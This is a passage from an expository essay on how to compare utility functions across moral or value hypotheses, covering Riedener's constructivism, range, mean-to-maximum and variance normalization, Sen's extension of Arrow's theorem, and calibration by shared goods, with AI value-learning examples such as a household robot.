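The same problem arises in decisions about ordinary facts. The standard theory, published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices, but it assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. Riedener's counterexample is an afternoon hike, which is worth more in sunshine than in rain. If we treat a hike in the rain as a separate outcome, Savage's theory requires preferences about acts that lead to a hike in the rain even when the sun is shining. State-dependent utility theory instead lets the utility of the hike vary with the weather.

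Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that this flexibility extends to probabilities. If one assignment of probabilities and state-dependent utilities fits an agent's preferences, so does any other probability assignment that is positive for the same states, once we rescale the utilities in each state to compensate.

They use currencies to illustrate the problem. In a simplified version with two states, a dollar buys 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second. An investor is indifferent between getting a dollar only in the first state and getting a dollar only in the second. If a dollar has the same value in both states, each state has a probability of 1/2. But the investor is also indifferent between getting 100 yen in the first state and getting 200 yen in the second, so the same preferences fit a probability of 2/3 for the first state if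 a yen has the same value in both.

When the states are ordinary facts, we can often find a prize whose value hardly depends on which state is true. For example, a free dinner is about as good whichever horse wins the race. But when the states are value hypotheses, they differ in the values they assign to outcomes, so calling a prize equally valuable under two of them already assumes an exchange rate between them.

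Bets on evidence run into this difficulty too. Suppose we can't observe which hypothesis is true, but we can observe a piece of evidence E that has a probability of 0.2 on the first hypothesis and 0.8 on the second. We offer the agent a prize if E occurs, and ask what fixed chance c of the same prize would be equally good. If the prize is worth g_i native units on hypothesis i, the agent is indifferent when

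c = (p_1·a_1·g_1·0.2 + p_2·a_2·g_2·0.8) / (p_1·a_1·g_1 + p_2·a_2·g_2).

The credences again appear only in products with the scale factors. Suppose the prize is worth one native unit on each hypothesis. An agent with 80% credence in the second hypothesis and an exchange rate of 1 will be indifferent at c = 0.68, and so will an agent with 50% credence in it and an exchange rate of 4. Paying the agent for accurate forecasts doesn't help, because the payment is also a prize that must be worth something on each hypothesis.

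Repeating the bets as evidence comes in doesn't help either, since Bayes' rule multiplies both agents' effective odds by the same factor. Even looking inside an AI system may not reveal the exchange rates. A program could store the effective weights under the label "credences" and set every scale factor to 1. It would make the same choices, before and after any evidence, as a program that stored the original credences and scale factors separately.

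Riedener separates the two quantities by considering what we would judge best if God had chosen the true axiology with a random device whose chances we know. Because the probabilities are given, these judgments reveal the exchange rates. Judgments about what is best under our actual uncertainty reveal the products, and dividing these by the exchange rates gives the credences. The person who thought Maria's death equally bad on both theories might also judge that two deaths if the first theory is true are as bad as one death if the second is. Their credences must then be 1/3 in the first theory and 2/3 in the second.

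Schervish and colleagues similarly add hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment determines both the state and the prize. These methods work if the agent can make the hypothetical judgments and makes them consistently, but no experimenter can offer the choices for real.

Riedener also describes a view called Weighted Value Maximisation, which gives each axiology a single weight without dividing it into confidence and stakes. These weights are enough for choosing between options, but we lose a way to criticize them. If someone gives a theory too much weight, we can't say whether they are too confident in it or are exaggerating what is at stake if it is true, and only overconfidence is a mistake about the evidence.

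### Do preferences determine the comparisons?

An agent's preferences may imply exchange rates that are not correct. Some philosophers doubt that correct rates exist. John Broome, whom Riedener quotes, compares averaging total well-being with well-being per person to averaging a distance with a speed.

Riedener responds by defining the comparisons in terms of choice under uncertainty, so that one theory's value difference is twice as large as another's exactly when it counts twice as much in determining which lotteries over pairs are better. Andrew Sepielli objected that such a definition assumes that maximizing expected value is correct. Riedener replies that the axioms and unanimity already imply that the overall ranking is a weighted sum. The definition only adds that those weights, once we factor out the probabilities, are the exchange rates.

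The definition leaves open which lotteries are better. In *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Riedener (2019) proposes that this depends on what an uncertain agent would conclude from ideal deliberation under norms for forming reasonable beliefs. On this view, comparisons between theories don't exist independently of uncertain agents. An agent's actual preferences reveal correct exchange rates only if they match the preferences this deliberation would support.

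In the book, Riedener suggests three such norms: simplicity, conservatism and coherence. Suppose someone has always believed that only pleasure is valuable, and then finds evidence that beauty is valuable too. Giving pleasure the same value on both theories is simpler than making it, say, 113.27 times as valuable on one of them. It is also more conservative, because people should change their beliefs no more than the evidence requires, and evidence about beauty is no reason to revise the value of pleasure. The coherence of a comparison depends on how well it fits the person's other beliefs, including their explanation of how they could have been wrong.

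Such explanations can support different exchange rates for different people. Suppose someone has always believed that only pleasure matters and now takes seriously a theory on which harming people is especially bad. They may think that, if the new theory is true, they had mistaken the badness of harm for a mere rule. They should then hold the value of helping people fixed and make harm worse on the new theory. Or they may think that, if the new theory is true, they had idealized kindness because they received so little of it as a child. They should then hold the badness of harm fixed and make helping less valuable on the new theory. Riedener accepts that the correct comparison can vary from person to person in this way.

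The most natural objection is that people deciding under moral uncertainty first ask how much is at stake on each theory and then form a preference, which they couldn't do if the preference defined the stakes. Riedener answers that the comparison of stakes and the corresponding fact about which lotteries are better are the same fact, so neither explains the other. That fact can still have an explanation, such as the norms of simplicity and coherence, as long as the explanation doesn't itself rely on a comparison of amounts. Anyone who holds that the comparison comes first needs to explain what it consists in.

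This answers the charge of circularity, but it gives limited help to someone who hasn't yet formed a preference. They can consult the norms, which work well when two theories share a value such as pleasure but offer much less guidance when the theories have little in common. Brian Hedden similarly objects that most people have few intuitions about which options are better under moral uncertainty, so a theory that starts from those intuitions has little to work with. Riedener thinks people have more of these intuitions than Hedden allows, and that where they have none there may be no fact to find. An agent needs some firm judgments to get any exchange rates from the theorem, but can then use it to extend those judgments consistently to harder cases.

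### Whose preferences would count for an AI?

An AI system's own preferences can't serve as the standard, because a system that maximizes a mixture satisfies Harsanyi's premises whatever scale factors it uses. If a programmer accidentally enters every number in v_2 a hundred times too small, the system will give the second hypothesis a hundredth of the weight the programmer intended. Testers can still present the system with trade-offs, calculate its effective weights from its choices, and check whether anyone would endorse them.

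The designers could set the exchange rates instead. According to the LessWrong post, the moral reasoning that selected the candidate utility functions and their probabilities should also set these rates. The designers of the household robot could ask how many dirty rooms would be as bad as one missed dinner, if the owner were equally likely to want cleaning or cooking. But two designers might give different answers even if they agreed about every hypothesis and credence, and on Riedener's view both could be reasonable. Any answer would also build the designers' own value judgment into a robot that is supposed to learn the owner's values.

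Asking the users seems fairer, since the hypotheses are about what they want, but a user who knows that they want dinner has no reason to have a view about trading dinner against the cleaning they might have wanted. If we ask how bad a dirty room would be for them, they will answer by their actual values, and a user who wanted cleaning would answer by theirs. We can't use either answer to convert one scale into the other. Users who are unsure of their own values are better placed, because they can think about lotteries over pairs the same way a morally uncertain person does.

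With several users, the exchange rates also have to compare different people's interests, which was Harsanyi's original problem. Unanimity is less compelling when people disagree about the facts. In an example of Riedener's, Felix has no doubt that tomorrow will bring rain, while Mariane is just as sure of snow, so both are happy to bet £100 on it. They agree to the bet only because at least one of them is mistaken, and it isn't obvious that a third party should count it as an improvement. Critch and Russell's machine acts on such agreements, which is why its weights shift toward whichever person predicted better.

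For comparisons between people, Riedener suggests taking the standpoint of society or a neutral decision-maker and applying the same norms. If Albert values only pleasure and Lydia values pleasure and equality, the simplest assumption is that they agree about the value of pleasure. An AI system could follow this procedure, but someone would have to decide what counts as simple and which explanations of error it should accept. Those decisions would influence the exchange rates, so the people affected by the system have a reason to want a say in them.

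## Can the range or spread of each utility function fix its unit?

Judgments about trade-offs between hypotheses can set the exchange rates between their utility functions, but often nobody has firm judgments. It is easier to calculate the rates from the functions themselves. We measure how widely each function's values spread across the options and divide the function by that spread, so that all the functions have the same spread before we average them.

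Dividing each utility function by its spread removes the effect of the unit it was written in. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", which gets undue weight when an agent adds the two. Switching from utils to micro-utils multiplies both a function and its spread by a million, so dividing by the spread cancels the change. But this alone gives no reason to think that functions with equal spreads have equal amounts at stake.

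### Three measures of spread

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization in 2000, under the name "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". In any situation, Lockhart treats the best available actions according to each theory as equally right, and does the same for the worst. The scale factor is

a_i = 1/(max v_i − min v_i),

where the maximum and minimum run over the available options. This holds the distance from worst to best equal. Economists who compare different people's utilities call it the zero-one rule.

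Mean-to-maximum normalization replaces the minimum with the average:

a_i = 1/(max v_i − mean v_i).

Armstrong finds this the most appealing rule in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. An agent that picks policies at random gets the mean of v_i on average, and an agent devoted to v_i gets the maximum, so the rule equalizes how much each function would gain if the agent stopped acting at random and maximized that function alone. But the rule can scale a function and its negative differently. Suppose one function gives nine options 0 and the tenth −10, while another gives nine options 0 and the tenth +10. The gap between mean and maximum is 1 for the first function and 9 for the second, so the function with the possible disaster gets nine times the scale factor of the one with an equally large possible success. Using the gap between minimum and mean instead, a rule that the economist Amartya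 Sen once mentioned, reverses the bias.

Variance normalization sets a_i = 1/σ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of v_i across the options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend it as the best way to give hypotheses with equal credence equal influence. A function that assigns every option the same value has no influence on the choice, so they measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest such flat function. If we plot functions as points, with one axis per option, the straight-line distance to the nearest flat function is proportional to the standard deviation. They admit that this measure of distance isn't obviously the right one, and another natural measure leads back to range normalization. A second argument, based on how much a tiny increase in a theory's credence improves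 the decision by that theory's own standard, also favours variance. For both arguments they need a measure over options, which sets how much each option counts towards the standard deviation. They suggest the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would give to facing various options before seeing any evidence.

### An option that nobody wants

All three rules make the exchange rate depend on which options are available. Mennen's two utility functions give options X, Y and Z the values (0, 1, 3) and (0, 2, 1), and the agent has equal credence in each function. Range normalization turns these values into (0, 1/3, 1) and (0, 1, 1/2). Z then has the highest sum, 1.5 compared with 1.33 for Y, so the agent chooses Z.

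Now suppose X becomes unavailable. Both hypotheses ranked it last, so its loss shouldn't matter. But Y and Z now get 0 and 1 on the first hypothesis and 1 and 0 on the second, so they tie. Mennen noticed this effect, using standard deviations, in *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*. On the native scales, Z is better by 2 on the first hypothesis and Y is better by 1 on the second, so Z wins whenever one unit on the second hypothesis is worth less than two units on the first.

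| Rule | Exchange rate with X | Choice | Exchange rate without X | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.50 | Z | 2 | Tie |
| Mean to maximum | 1.67 | Z | 2 | Tie |
| Variance | 1.53 | Z | 2 | Tie |

The tie becomes a reversal if the agent has 51% credence in the second hypothesis. Range normalization then leads it to choose Z when X is available and Y when it isn't. Anyone who controls which options are available can therefore steer the agent by adding options that it will never take.

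Normalizing only over the Pareto-efficient options prevents dominated options from affecting the comparison. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) bases a measure of social inefficiency on such a normalization, and credits Kenneth Arrow with noticing in 1951 that normalizing over all alternatives makes dominated ones matter. In our example, X is never efficient, so Y and Z tie with or without it. But an efficient option that the agent rejects can still shift the exchange rate. If we add W, worth 0 on the first hypothesis and 5 on the second, the ranges become 3 and 4, the exchange rate falls to 0.75, and Z beats Y.

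Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that it is sometimes acceptable for the menu to matter, and borrow an example from Sen. A polite guest may leave the last apple in a basket but take one if there are two. The example doesn't help much here, because a second apple changes what taking an apple means, from depriving others to helping oneself, whereas the presence of X changes nothing about Y or Z.

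### One decision or all of them

Lockhart's rule is narrow because it recalculates the scale factors for every decision. A broad rule sets them once, using all the decisions the agent might face.

Narrow rules have a serious fault when there are only two options. Every function that isn't indifferent then has one better option and one worse, and any measure of spread makes the gap between them equal for all functions. Strength of preference disappears, and the agent simply sides with whichever hypotheses have more total credence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that this leads to cycles. They consider three theories:

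| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent chooses B over A because R and T, with a total credence of 0.7, prefer it. It chooses C over B, again because theories with a total credence of 0.7 prefer it. But it chooses A over C, because S and T, with a total credence of 0.6, prefer it. If the agent starts with A and pays a small fee for each swap it prefers, it will trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up where it started with less money. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, similarly objects that Lockhart's principle can lead to courses of action that are dominated by others.

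A broad rule avoids the cycle by keeping the scale factors fixed. If A, B and C are the only options, each theory's range is 2. The options then score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on the native scales, and the agent prefers C to B and B to A whichever pair it faces.

A broad rule also allows some decisions to matter more than others under the same theory. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, and a narrow rule erases the difference. Peitler and Schlag take an example from Pearce in which five children can receive x or y. With x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. With y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options on the menu, range normalization sets the gap between them to 1 for each child, so the sum favors x by four to one. To see how little the extra toy matters, we have to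 compare it with options that aren't on the menu, such as the death of one of the other four.

A broad rule requires somebody to say which decisions count, and how much. The agent must know roughly where an option lies among all the options it could ever face. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this difficulty because they want to say what the correct choice is, whether or not people can easily work it out. They use the fundamental prior rather than the agent's current probabilities, because those change as the agent learns, and the exchange rates would change with them. The agent might then make a choice that it knows it will soon regret.

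Keeping the old rates also causes problems. A commenter on Armstrong's later post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, imagines someone who normalizes total utilitarianism while unsure how large the universe is. If the universe turns out to be much larger than expected, that person will devote almost all their effort to total utilitarianism, and if much smaller, almost none. Armstrong considered recalculating the scale for each possible size, which would give total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones, but he didn't regard that as a solution either.

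### Sophie and the murderer

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use another case to argue against range normalization. Sophie has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden and always forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

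If we normalize over the full range of each theory, a single lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Suppose the lie would save four people, and that each counts as one happy life. The gain is 4 out of a range of 20 billion, so Sophie should lie only if her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion.

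The absolutist theory has this power because it puts every option at one end of its range or the other, so nearly every choice between options it ranks differently has the highest possible stakes. The utilitarian theory assigns its extreme values to possibilities that Sophie will never face, so when the two ranges are scaled to the same size, the differences between her actual options become small.

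Under a narrow version of the rule, Sophie should lie, since each theory would have a gap of 1 between lying and telling the truth, and utilitarianism has 99% of the credence. But the rule would give the same answer if the lie only spared her family a minor inconvenience, so it reaches the right answer here for a reason that ignores how much is at stake.

In the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, one commenter objected that range normalization lets remote counterfactual possibilities determine behaviour. Armstrong replied that the extremes are the best and worst expected results of the agent's own policies, which are less extreme than the best and worst things that could ever happen. This helps Sophie only a little, because if the absolutist theory keeps its two levels, she should lie only if her best and worst policies differ by fewer than about 400 lives on the utilitarian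 theory.

Variance normalization also counts the options between the extremes, but whether this makes it better than range normalization depends on the measure over options. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of the options, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.5. Sophie should then lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian theory is below about 200 lives. If options at the extremes of ten billion lives make up even one part in a million billion of the measure, the standard deviation is above 300. So variance normalization improves on the range only if catastrophes and utopias get almost no weight, and that judgment has to come from the agent's prior.

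### The rule with the best formal properties

Armstrong compared these rules on whether they give the same scale when someone describes the same decision differently, and range normalization did best.

| Does the rule's verdict survive? | Range | Mean to maximum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a function upside down leaves its scale factor alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing an option twice changes nothing | Yes | No | No |
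| Learning an irrelevant fact before acting changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing an option nobody wants changes nothing | No | No | No |

The second row matters because people can describe options as finely as they like. In the example with X, Y and Z, mean-to-maximum normalization chooses Z. Listing Y twice, perhaps as "Y with the left hand" and "Y with the right hand", changes the means and raises the exchange rate from 1.67 to 2.33, so the rule chooses Y instead. Variance normalization still chooses Z after that change, but listing Z four times raises its exchange rate to 2.10, and then it too chooses Y. A measure that divides an option's weight among its copies would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which options are copies.

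For the third row, Armstrong imagines an agent that will see whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected. The colour doesn't affect utility under any hypothesis, but the agent can now follow policies that respond to it. Suppose its two original policies were worth 0 and 1. If each colour is equally likely, it now has four policies, worth 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The exchange rate between the functions doesn't change if every function's variance falls by the same factor. But if the star is visible only in circumstances where the agent's choices affect utility under just one hypothesis, only that hypothesis's variance falls and its scale factor grows, so an agent using the rule could never safely ignore irrelevant details.

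These results don't conflict with the Sophie case. Range normalization uses only the best and worst options, so copies and irrelevant facts don't affect it, but this is also why it gives the absolutist theory so much power. The variance rule also uses the options in between, so its result depends on how many there are. Despite the table, Armstrong finds the range conceptually odd, since it isn't clear why the worst possible outcome should help set the scale, and suspects that using it encourages extortion.

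In the later post, Armstrong tried to keep the idea behind the mean-to-maximum rule without counting options. The new baseline is a "random dictator" policy, which picks a hypothesis at random according to the credences and takes the option that hypothesis ranks highest. Each function's unit is the gap between its own best option and this baseline. Copies of options no longer matter, nor do options like X that no hypothesis ranks first. But the rule counts credences twice. If the agent has 90% credence in one of two hypotheses, the baseline is already close to that hypothesis's best option, so the gap is small and the scale factor is large. The agent then multiplies by the 90% again. With two hypotheses, this squares the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1. Armstrong saw the problem, but each of the obvious repairs he knew of made the scale jump suddenly in some cases.

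### Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem

None of these rules survives the removal of an option nobody wants, and no cleverer rule of this kind could do so without giving up something else. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that combine several people's rankings into one. Sen extended it in 1970 to utility functions, and it applies equally well to hypotheses. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that meets these conditions:

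- It works for every combination of utility functions.
- It always produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.
- If every hypothesis prefers x to y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of x and y depends only on the values of x and y. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No hypothesis is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states Sen's result that no rule meets all five conditions if it must also give the same ranking whenever we replace any v_i by a_i·v_i + b_i, where a_i and b_i can differ between hypotheses. This extra requirement means that the utilities are cardinal (measured on an interval scale) but not comparable between functions.

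Utilities contain more information than rankings, but the extra information doesn't help because independence lets the rule use only two values per hypothesis at a time. Suppose a hypothesis gives x a value of 3 and y a value of 1. Multiplying by 500 and subtracting 500 turns these into 1,000 and 0. By choosing a and b, we can turn any two unequal values into any other two in the same order. A rule that has to ignore such changes can use only which option each hypothesis ranks higher, so Arrow's original theorem applies, as Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004) explain in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*.

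The proposals differ in which condition they give up. Following the most probable theory, and using the next most probable only to break ties, makes the most probable theory a dictator. Range normalization is unaffected by rescaling, as Sen requires, but it violates independence, because the extremes of the menu affect how Y compares with Z. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of it by weakening Arrow's assumptions as little as they can. They point out that Arrow also tacitly assumed that the overall ranking doesn't depend on the menu. Weakening that assumption gives range normalization within each menu. Weakening independence instead gives range normalization over all possible alternatives, which is a broad rule. Both theorems also assume anonymity, meaning that swapping two individuals' preferences doesn't change the overall ranking. For hypotheses, this amounts to assuming that those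 with equal credence should be treated equally, which is part of what we wanted to justify.

Fixed exchange rates avoid Sen's theorem in a different way, by violating the requirement to ignore separate rescaling, since rescaling one function alone can change the choice. A weighted sum whose rates never change satisfies independence because it compares Y with Z using only their own values. It also satisfies the other four conditions, as long as at least two hypotheses have positive weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, information about the strength of preferences is useful only if we can compare strengths between individuals.

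A weighted sum with fixed weights treats v_1 and 10·v_1 as different inputs, although they represent the same preferences. Something other than those preferences therefore has to determine which one to use. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't remove this need, because it takes the overall ranking as given and shows only that a weighted sum must represent it.

### When one function is a relabelling of another

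Nearly everyone would agree on the exchange rate between two utility functions in one case. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 0 on one hypothesis and 0, 2 and 3 on the other, and each hypothesis has a credence of 1/2. Swapping the names of the first and third options turns each function into the other. Any exchange rate other than 1 would favour one hypothesis, and the preferences give no reason to do that. The agent should therefore add the functions as they stand and choose the second option, which scores 4 while the others score 3.

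Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, calls this the one clear and easy case, but notes that it is fragile because it does not cover credences of 49% and 51%. Armstrong extends it to functions that, after rescaling, assign the same values to the options in a different order. We can then describe the agent as having a single utility function and being unsure which option is which. That is ordinary uncertainty about facts, so the agent can average the functions using any credences. Every rule that normalizes each function separately gives the same result, because the rescaled functions have the same range, mean and variance.

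Cotton-Barratt rightly suspected that the argument concluded more than its premises supported, but guessed that matching the options differently would change the recommendation. Armstrong correctly answered that it wouldn't, since shuffling a list doesn't change its values. The problem is that the agent could equally treat the second hypothesis as ten times the single function with its labels shuffled, which would represent the same preferences. Using one function for both hypotheses therefore assumes an exchange rate of 1 instead of deriving it.

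The argument also gives inconsistent results when we apply it to one decision at a time. Theories R, S and T each assign the values 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so with all three options available the argument gives them equal scale factors, and the agent prefers C to A. If we remove B and rescale each theory's two remaining values to 0 and 1, the theories again share the same list of values, but with equal scale factors the agent now prefers A to C, by 0.6 to 0.4. Any two opposed preferences over two options are relabellings of each other, so the argument applies to every choice between two options and produces the same cycles as the narrow rules. It can be consistent only if the symmetry extends over all the options the agent might face, and few pairs of real theories match that closely.

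Even perfect symmetry between preferences may not be enough to fix the units. The two travellers had identical preferences, but Cardiff was a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other, and more was at stake for one of them. The symmetry argument is convincing when the hypotheses themselves are interchangeable, as when an agent knows that its owner wants one of two identical boxes but doesn't know which. If one hypothesis is about human suffering and the other is about the beauty of landscapes, matching utilities look more like a coincidence than a reason to use the same unit. Armstrong himself concludes that the argument is suggestive but doesn't prove that functions should be normalized separately.

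### Can a hypothesis be treated unfairly?

If the statistics don't measure what is at stake, the case for these rules has to rest on fairness. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for equal say by showing that a common unit can favour one theory. If we assume average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds containing one person, the total view determines almost every decision about population, as in Armstrong's example. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds with 10^100 people, the average view determines almost all of these decisions.

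In their other example, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining credence to a theory that puts the same value on a life but permits lying only to achieve something as good as saving 10^100 lives. This person must not lie even to save everyone on Earth.

They also state the obvious reply that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake, we represent it correctly by giving it little influence. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, makes a similar objection to Lockhart's principle, which treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake.

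To test this, we need a case where we know how the stakes compare. Suppose Susan, the doctor with a human patient and a chimpanzee, can either cure Anne's headache, which is worth 1, or save Charlotte's life, which is worth 100 if chimpanzee welfare counts and nothing if it doesn't. Susan has 60% credence that chimpanzee welfare doesn't count. A point of Anne's welfare is worth the same on both hypotheses, so curing the headache has an expected value of 1 and saving Charlotte has an expected value of 40. Narrow range normalization sets the gap between the two options to 1 on each hypothesis, so curing the headache wins by 0.6 to 0.4, which doesn't seem fair to anyone.

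A broad rule has a subtler flaw. Suppose that, over all of Susan's decisions, human welfare can vary by 50 points and chimpanzee welfare by 100, independently of each other. The utility function's range is then 50 if chimpanzees don't count and 150 if they do. Normalization makes a point of Anne's welfare worth three times as much on the first hypothesis as on the second, even though Susan has no doubt about how much Anne matters.

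When we know the true exchange rate, equal say can only distort it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, but they describe two other uses for it. An agent might deliberately depart from the true rates so that an improbable theory with enormous stakes can't control everything it does. Or there may be no true rates, and the agent needs some principled way to choose. The first use protects the agent from fanaticism. That is a reasonable aim, but it only calls for limiting the influence of extreme theories, which doesn't require giving all theories the same spread. The second use has more force, because if there is no fact about which theory has more at stake, equal say can't misrepresent the stakes. An equal spread is then at least a rule that people could agree on before knowing which theory it would favour,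 though they would still have to agree on a measure of spread and a set of options.

Fairness has a clearer meaning when the hypotheses stand for people. Suppose a company sells the same household robot to thousands of owners, and its 50% credence in "the owner wants cooking" reflects that half of them do. If the company sets the exchange rate too low for cooking, the robots will neglect the owners who want cooking. Those owners have paid as much as everyone else and can reasonably complain.

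Giving every utility function the same range may still seem unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice discusses an objection by the philosopher Daniel Hausman to treating everyone's best outcome as equally good. If one person is content with cheap food and another is satisfied only by caviar, it isn't obviously fair to count the cheap meal and the caviar as equal. Two owners who share a robot could have the same dispute if one is happy with a tidy kitchen and the other won't be happy until the whole house is clean.

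## Can a shared good or an absolute scale of value supply a common unit?

Range and variance normalization measure how widely a function's values spread and ignore what the function values. A natural alternative is to pick something that every hypothesis values, such as a dollar, a human life or a familiar pleasure, and give it the same value on all of them. If this good is worth g_i native units on hypothesis i, the scale factor is

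a_i = 1/g_i,

and the exchange rate a_2/a_1 is g_1/g_2. Susan, the doctor with a human patient and a chimpanzee, was calibrating in this way when she took a point of Anne's welfare to be worth the same on both of her hypotheses.

### Common ground between theories

Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, proposed a version of this for moral theories, in which we find two options whose difference in value we know to be the same on both theories and use that difference as the unit. This leaves open how we could know that the difference is the same. Sepielli (2009) suggested that, for three options A, B and C, if the ratio of the A–B difference to the B–C difference is the same on both theories, then the A–B difference is the same size on both.

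MacAskill and colleagues show that this test contradicts itself. They compare utilitarianism, which counts every year of life equally, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who have less. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if someone saves her. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first, so the ratio is 1 and the theories pass the test. Saving one girl is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If Annie and Betty are instead both 64, the theories still pass the test, but saving one of them is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit now equals about 17 utilitarian units (MacAskill and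 colleagues round 0.54 to 0.5 and get 18). Sepielli later gave up the test because of this objection.

Christian Tarsney looks for shared reasons instead of shared ratios. If one theory values pleasure and beauty, and another values beauty and knowledge, then beauty should have the same value on both unless something explains a difference. This method can also fail with three theories. Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on another, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on a third. If we hold knowledge fixed between the first two theories and beauty fixed between the last two, pleasure is worth half as much on the third theory as on the first, so we can't also hold pleasure fixed between those two.

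Tarsney answers that a person with these beliefs needs to explain why pleasure is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes people must have beliefs about how the value of pleasure compares across theories, which is what the sceptic doubts.

Calibration is most convincing when one theory is another with something added. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, compares hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, with "hedonism+", which also values personal autonomy. If both theories value pleasure for the same reasons, we can reasonably give pleasure the same value on both. We can then work out the value of autonomy from how hedonism+ trades it off against pleasure.

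A theory that values two goods can also supply a common unit for two theories that each value only one of them. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both are valuable, but is certain how they would compare if both were. If a particular pleasure would be worth 100 and a particular achievement 200 on the combined theory, Abel can use the same numbers on the theories that value only pleasure or only achievement. Beth is like Abel, except that she thinks the two goods would be incomparable if both were valuable. Her combined theory therefore gives her no common unit, and it seems reasonable for her to regard the two simpler theories as incomparable too.

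### The choice of good decides the result

Hypotheses that share several goods usually disagree about how much those goods are worth relative to each other, so we can hold only one of them fixed. Suppose an agent thinks a human's life is worth the lives of either 1 chicken or 1,000,000 chickens, with a credence of 1/2 in each. If it holds the human's value at 1, a chicken is worth either 1 or 0.000001, which averages about 0.5, so a human is worth about 2 chickens. If it holds the chicken's value at 1, a human is worth either 1 or 1,000,000, which averages about 500,000, so a human is worth about 500,000 chickens.

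The value of a dollar depends on what it can buy, so money is not a neutral unit. Suppose that saving a chicken costs $1 and saving a human costs $5,000. If humans and chickens have equal value, the best use of a dollar is to save a chicken. If a human is worth a million chickens, the best use is to pay 1/5,000 of the cost of saving a human. Setting the value of a dollar's best use to 1 under both hypotheses produces a third answer.

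| Good with a fixed value of 1 | Average value of a chicken | Average value of a human | Chickens per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human life | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| A dollar, put to its best use | 0.5025 | 2,500.5 | About 5,000 |
| A chicken's life | 1 | 500,000.5 | About 500,000 |

An agent that can save either one human or 1,000 chickens will save the chickens if it holds the human's value fixed, and the human if it holds either of the other two fixed. Using the dollar as the unit also brings back a problem with range normalization, because a dollar's value depends on the available options. If the cost of saving a human fell to $100, a human would be worth only about 100 chickens, even though nothing about humans or chickens had changed.

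The choice of which good to value equally on both views can even determine whether a life counts as worth living on average. Brian Tomasik's example, in Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, is Jim, who has a happy childhood, develops cancer at 23 and dies after months of pain. A traditional utilitarian thinks that Jim's happiness outweighs his suffering by ten to one, and a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight, thinks that the suffering outweighs the happiness by ten to one. Suppose the happiness is worth 10 and the suffering −1 on the traditional view. If the happiness is also worth 10 on the negative view, the suffering is worth −100, and at equal credences Jim's life averages 0.5·9 + 0.5·(−90) = −40.5. If the suffering is instead worth −1 on both views, the happiness is worth 0.1 on the negative view, and his life averages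 0.5·9 + 0.5·(−0.9) = 4.05.

The gap is infinite when one of the theories is absolutist. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost sure of utilitarianism, on which the ten lives are worth 10 and the lie −0.01. He also has a small credence in an absolutist theory, on which saving lives is good but no number of lives justifies a lie. If a life is worth the same on both theories, the lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist theory, and Doug must not lie however small his credence in it. If instead the lie is equally bad on both, saving lives has only infinitesimal value on the absolutist theory, and Doug should lie.

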